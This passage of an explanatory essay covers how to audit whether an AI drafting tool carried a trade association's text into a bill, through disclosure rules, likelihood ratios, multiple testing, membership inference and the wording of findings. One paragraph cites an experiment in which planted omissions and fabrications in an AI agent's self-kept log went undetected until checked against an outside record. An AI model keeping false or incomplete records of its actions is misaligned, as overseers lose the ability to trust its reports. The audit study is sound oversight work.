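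Courts may also be unwilling to check whether a human produced a law. The law newsletter The New Digest compares the problem with the US Constitution's rule that tax bills must start in the House of Representatives. Some Supreme Court justices have considered striking down a law that broke this rule, but doing so is controversial because it may intrude on Congress's powers. Checking for a human author would raise the same objection. Since *Field v. Clark* (1892), federal courts have also generally accepted the presiding officers' signatures as proof that Congress passed a bill. California's voters could tell their state's courts to look beyond the signatures, but the courts would then have to examine aides' chats and notes.

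The penalty might discourage legislatures from keeping the records needed to apply the amendment. Anyone who lost a fight over a law would have a reason to sue and demand the prompt logs, and a legislature that kept thorough logs would be easier to sue than one that kept none.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that legislators who rely too much on AI may stop thinking problems through and "start to abdicate to AI tools". But people have biases and limitations too, and Coglianese thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking. Both points are plausible, and which matters more probably depends on how carefully each office reads its drafts.

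### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

Supporters of disclosure argue that people can't question a use of AI they don't know about. Skerry's organisation opposes AI in federal rulemaking altogether and treats safeguards as a way to limit the harm. Skerry's memo cites the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure. The Conference has suggested that transparency can help legitimise AI systems and let people inside and outside an agency review its decisions.

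Agencies have to disclose the technical studies and data behind a proposed rule, and Skerry cites an analysis by the group Governing for Impact that extends this requirement to computer models. If a court agreed that a language model's output is comparable, an agency that relied on that output to set a threshold might have to publish it. The case for disclosure is stronger when the model analysed evidence than when it only edited the wording. In October 2025, the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Education Department to find out how much it had used AI in rulemaking.

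One objection is that AI labels will soon be too common to be informative. Suppose 95% of bills with a hidden lobbyist's provision carried a label, and so did 90% of bills without one. Bills with a hidden provision would be only about 1.06 times as likely to be labeled (0.95 / 0.90), so a label would give an auditor almost no reason to suspect one bill more than another. Labels would be informative only while AI drafting was unusual, or if they included a description of what the AI had done.

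Opponents also worry about stigma. In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited Google's Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians attacked him for it. Officials who saw this could easily conclude that using AI quietly is safer. But the critics had a legitimate complaint, that an AI answer was guiding a government decision, and they could make it only because Lee had been open. Other politicians have volunteered that they used AI. NPR lists Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona Republican who used ChatGPT for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes, and two Democrats, Clyde Vanel of New York and Ro Khanna of California.

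I think enforcement is the more serious problem. None of the documents that Sanford reviewed carried the labels required by Everett's rule, and detectors raise too many false alarms for outsiders to catch such omissions reliably. A rule like that mostly burdens honest offices, because others can ignore it at little risk.

Singling out AI is also odd, since bills carry no label when a lobbyist wrote them. A voter who wants to know whose interests a bill serves would surely rather know that a trade association wrote an exemption in it than that a chatbot corrected its grammar.

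Ascher suggests a more limited disclosure, in which agency lawyers and policymakers who review AI output also see the prompts. They can then check whether the user was steering the answer. In the invented case, a committee lawyer with the prompt would notice that the aide had asked for a bill on "large data centres" and never mentioned 50 megawatts. This disclosure avoids public stigma and reaches someone who can still change the text. But Ascher also warns that officials under pressure may rubber-stamp what the model gives them, and disclosing the prompt only helps if they read it.

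### Which rule would have exposed the association's bill

None of these rules would definitely have told the aide or the public that the exemption matched the association's model bill. How close they come depends on how the exemption got into the draft:

| Source of the exemption | Closest existing rule | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The aide's request | Public-records laws | The prompt, if the office kept it and has to release it |
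| The vendor's system prompt | Enhanced tier of the US procurement guidance | The instruction, to a federal agency that asks |
| A document in the tool's library | The same tier's request for features that cite sources | The association's bill, if the tool shows what it retrieved |
| The developer's training | Model summaries in the minimum tier | The general training process, but probably not one bill |
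| A lobbyist's edit | Lobbying registers | The client and the subject, but rarely the wording |

Source-citing features fit this case best, since the exemption probably came through the library. A note beside the sentence would have warned the aide, before the bill left the office, that the tool had retrieved two passages from a trade association's model bill. But the federal guidance makes such features optional, the Energy Department's contract clause doesn't require them, and neither applies to a legislature. Public-records laws are also weaker here than they were in Bellingham and Kingsland. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and many state legislatures shield at least some of their drafting files.

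A legislature could fill the gap by requiring the sponsor of every bill, whether or not AI helped draft it, to file a list of the outside documents that supplied any of the bill's operative text, including documents that a drafting tool retrieved. The aide would then have to list the association's bill whether it had arrived by email, on paper or through a search.

Such a list couldn't include text that a model had memorised in training, and if the tool had retrieved a state law copied from the association's bill, the list would name only the state. It could also be too long to be useful if the tool retrieved dozens of documents for every request, unless sponsors listed only those that match a provision. But outsiders could check it much more easily than an AI label. A journalist who found the association's sentence in the bill but no mention of the association on the list could ask the sponsor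 about the omission.

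## Reaching a finding from combined evidence

By this stage, the auditor of the invented bill may have a detector score, a matching sentence, several hundred reruns and an interview with the aide. Each bears on a different question, and an auditor who combines them into one verdict can easily accuse someone of more than the evidence supports.

Forensic scientists have the same problem. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, separates where a trace came from, what somebody did, and whether they committed an offence. An expert might link fibres to a particular jumper without being able to say whether its owner broke a window, and should leave guilt to the court. An auditor can grade findings about a policy text in a similar way:

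| Finding | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone used AI on the text | A log, a disclosure or an admission (detectors raise too many false alarms to settle this for a single document) |
| The text matches a source | A shared detail that rarely appears in drafts written without the source |
| The tool received the source | A retrieval log, upload record or saved prompt from the drafting session |
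| The source changed the provision | Proof that the tool received it, plus reruns with and without it that differ by more than chance would explain |
| Someone intended the change | That person's own words from before or during drafting, such as a prompt, an email or a dated note |

An auditor can sometimes show what someone intended without showing whether it changed the outcome. In Bellingham, the prompts showed that an employee wanted to exclude a vendor, but it is unclear whether the resulting requirement decided the contract.

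A finding about intention also has to specify who intended what. The association presumably wants its exemption in as many laws as possible, but it may never have heard of this bill. The vendor's staff wanted to spare small operators paperwork and may have no opinion on data centres.

### Making the claim specific enough to check

The claim "the association's document got into the bill" is too vague to test. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that an auditor should specify four things before reaching a verdict: the policy or standard to apply, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

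For the invented bill, the claim could be that the tool's search passed at least one passage of the association's model bill to the model during the aide's drafting sessions. One authentic entry in the vendor's retrieval log would support it. To contradict it, the auditor would need a complete log, and the vendor's own log isn't proof that nothing was left out, even if it is digitally signed. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. Checks on a log that an AI agent's software kept about itself caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

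For a drafting tool, the outside record could be the developer's bill to the vendor. If the vendor's log shows 800 input tokens and the developer charged for 6,000, the log is missing some of the input.

### What the exemption shows without a log

Suppose the vendor has lost its retrieval log for that week, and the auditor must estimate how likely it is that the association's bill reached the tool when the aide used it. The auditor knows that the vendor's line about small operators was active. In reruns with that line active, the exemption appeared 80% of the time with the bill and 20% of the time without it.

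That depends partly on how likely it was before anyone considered the exemption. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the rule that forensic analysts use to compare texts:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio, already used for details that two texts share, is here 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. Suppose other offices' saved sessions show that the tool retrieved the association's bill for 20% of similar requests. The odds that it retrieved the bill in this case are then 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 before the evidence and 0.25 × 4 = 1 after it, which is a 50% chance.

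Counting sessions gives the same answer. In 100 such sessions, the tool would receive the bill in 20 and produce the exemption in 16 of those. It would also produce the exemption in 16 of the 80 sessions without the bill. So half of the 32 drafts with the exemption would come from sessions with the bill.

A journalist might see the 80% figure and report an 80% chance that the tool had used the association's document. This mistake is called the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance of the exemption given the document with the chance of the document given the exemption. The second depends heavily on the starting point:

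| Chance beforehand that the tool received the bill | Chance after seeing the exemption |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |

With 100 reruns per version, the 95% interval for the ratio is about 2.7 to 6.0, so the 50% could be from 40% to 60% even if the starting figure is exactly right. On the Forensic Science Regulator's verbal scale, a ratio between 3 and 10 means only that the observations are "slightly more probable" under one account than the other.

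The chance that the tool received the bill and the exemption depended on it is lower. The reruns implied at least a 75% chance that the exemption depended on the bill if the tool had received it. Without the log, the chance that both are true is therefore at least 0.50 × 0.75, or 37.5%. If the vendor recovered the log and it listed the bill, the chance would be at least 75%. The log still couldn't show whether anyone wanted the exemption.

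Access to records seems to matter a lot. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 cases in which people tried to hold someone accountable for an algorithm. Among the resolved cases, 93% of those with access to evidence succeeded, compared with 9% of those without. Stronger cases may be more likely to gain access, so access probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### When ratios can be multiplied

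*A defense of Columbo* (2010) explains that likelihood ratios from independent pieces of evidence multiply. The pieces must be independent under each hypothesis. Whether the auditor assumes that the tool received the bill or that it didn't, learning about one piece of evidence must not change the probability of the other.

Suppose the draft also defines capacity by the contracted grid connection, as the association's bill does. This definition appears in 60% of reruns with the bill and 10% of reruns without it, a ratio of 6. Multiplying this by the exemption's ratio of 4 gives a combined ratio of 24, which would raise the chance that the tool received the bill from 20% to 86%.

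But a water bill has little reason to define electrical capacity unless it sets a threshold in megawatts. Suppose the definition never appears without the exemption. Among drafts that have the exemption, the definition appears in 75% of those written with the bill (60 out of 80) and 50% of those written without it (10 out of 20), so it contributes a ratio of only 1.5. The correct combined ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6, and the chance is 60%.

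The auditor can avoid this mistake by counting the reruns that contain both features. Multiplying an alignment score by an embedding score for the same sentence would also be wrong, since both largely measure the same resemblance. Even a copy of the association's bill in the aide's inbox may not be independent evidence, because an aide who had read it might have asked for the exemption without uploading anything.

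### Rival explanations

Before blaming the association's document, the auditor should check at least these alternatives:

| Alternative | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The writer wanted the exemption anyway | Read the request and anything the writer said or wrote before the draft |
| The draft and the association's bill have a common source | Search older statutes, and look for details that the draft shares with them but not with the association's bill |
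| The model adds such exemptions by default | Rerun the request without the bill or the vendor's line |
| A person added the exemption later | Compare the saved drafts and ask the editors |
| The match is a coincidence that turned up in a wide search | Count everything the auditor searched, and repeat the test on new drafts |

The likelihood ratio can change greatly with the alternative. The 20% figure describes drafts written without the association's bill or any copy of it. Suppose the real alternative is that the tool retrieved a state law with the same exemption, and that 70% of drafts written with that law contain the exemption. The ratio then falls from 4 to 80/70, or about 1.1, and the exemption barely helps distinguish the two sources. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that testing an accusation against its simple denial tends to make the evidence look as strong as possible.

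Later edits weaken the evidence too. If the auditor has only the published bill, and there is a 10% chance that someone would have added the exemption to a draft without one, the two percentages become 82% and 28%, and their ratio becomes 2.9.

### Choosing the tests in advance

If the association's bill affects none of the provisions, 40 independent tests at the 5% significance level still have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so the p-value for each provision has to fall below 0.125%.

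A rise from 10 to 22 drafts out of 100 has a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time if the document had no effect. That is strong enough evidence for a single test chosen in advance, but not for one of 40 tests. The rise from 20 to 80 drafts is strong enough by a wide margin in both cases. When counting tests, the auditor has to include every provision they examined, even those they dropped after finding nothing interesting.

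The correction also makes small real effects easier to miss. Since drafts are quick to generate, it is often better to use one batch to find suspicious provisions and a fresh batch to test the one or two most important.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. It also recommends leaving auditors free to follow up on surprises. An auditor can do both by stating which tests were planned and which came later.

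### Why membership tests can't prove the training route

If the exemption keeps appearing and no document or instruction explains it, the auditor may suspect that the model learned it from the association's bill in training. Membership inference tests are meant to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, typically by checking whether the model assigns it unusually high probability.

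*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody can establish the false positive rate of such a test on a commercial model. An auditor would have to know how the model would have scored the text if the developer had left it out of the training data, and outsiders can't retrain the model to find out. Comparing the text with documents written after training doesn't solve the problem, because newer documents differ in other ways.

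Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created the missing comparison for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B. They repeated a late stage of its training, adding one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs, and used the original model as the control. Their main test detected only 3.8% of new documents the model had been trained on once, at a false positive rate of 1%, and a refined version detected 8.8%.

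A positive result from the main test would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, about the same as the exemption's. A negative result would have a ratio of 96.2 / 99, or 0.97, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

Repetition makes documents easier to detect, and Banaei and colleagues could detect most of them once the model had trained on them somewhere between four and eight times. A model bill that a dozen states copied might therefore be easier to detect, but distinguishing the association's text from the states' would then be difficult. Tests on collections are also stronger than tests on single documents. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, though they needed comparable documents from outside the training data and a very similar model for reference.

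Auditors of commercial models usually have neither. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 membership tests, and the best scored 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests become less accurate if the developer paraphrases documents before training on them. The paper also points out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case about books, relied on documents and the company's admissions instead of technical analysis of the model.

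Authors can set up a sound test by adding a random number to a text before publishing it, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If the association had put a random nine-digit number in its bill, and the model later assigned that number a higher probability than each of 999,999 random alternatives, the false positive rate would be about one in a million. The result would show that the number reached the training data, most likely with the bill, but not that the bill caused the exemption.

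### How much evidence an audit needs

AI auditing has no agreed standard of proof. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo yearly independent audits, but the rules on evidence require only that it be relevant, sufficient and reliable. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared early audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors had checked the same obligations inconsistently. They accept that very detailed standards could be too rigid for such different platforms.

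Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and describe what an audit at each level can't detect. At the lowest level, auditors have limited access and mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At the highest level, which isn't feasible yet, auditors could rule out significant deception. If the auditor of the invented bill relied on a system prompt that the vendor supplied and nobody checked, the audit would be near the bottom of this scale, and the auditor should say so in the report.

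They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That is reasonable when deciding whether to trust a vendor, but risky when tracing a provision. Suppose 60% of vendors whose tool had retrieved the association's bill would refuse to share the log, and 45% of other vendors would also refuse, to protect trade secrets. The likelihood ratio for a refusal would be only 1.3. It is fairer here to follow Zhao in calling the claim undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it.

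### Publishing the finding

The auditor should publish the claim as originally written, the aide's request, the model version and settings, every draft (including those without the exemption), the coders' instructions and the number of provisions examined. If the vendor's prompt is confidential, a second auditor can repeat the runs under a confidentiality agreement.

Each finding also needs a statement of its limits. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this a standard part of any claim based on records, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes records that list both the claims they support and the claims they don't. A retrieval log, for example, would list as unsupported the claims that the retrieved passages affected the draft and that anyone read them.

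Readers should check that the evidence supports each claim, even if the conclusion looks right. When Yoo gave a model internal evidence from the wrong case, 39 of its 60 audit reports were largely correct about the policy passage but seriously misused that evidence. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

Before publication, the aide, the legislator, the vendor and the association should each see the findings that concern them and have time to reply. Brundage and colleagues would let an audited company correct factual errors, add evidence and have its objections recorded, but not control the conclusions. A reply may also include new evidence, such as an old speech in which the legislator promised the same exemption.

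Careful wording can prevent a false accusation:

| Avoid | Write instead |
|---|---|
| Lobbyists wrote the exemption | The exemption closely matches a sentence in the association's model bill |
| The draft is consistent with industry influence | The exemption appeared in 80 of 100 reruns with the association's bill and 20 of 100 without it |
| The aide never wanted the exemption | The aide's saved request doesn't mention an exemption |
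| The association had no contact with the office | The auditor found no contact in the emails that the office supplied |

The Forensic Science Regulator discourages the phrase "consistent with" when an expert has only one side's account, because the same findings may fit the other side's account equally well. It also distinguishes between not finding a material and the material being absent.

If the vendor recovered the log and it listed the association's bill, a fair finding might read: "The tool gave the model two passages from the association's model bill. Based on reruns, these passages probably led to the exemption. The aide didn't ask for the exemption, but the office now supports it. The auditor found no evidence that anyone at the association knew about this bill."
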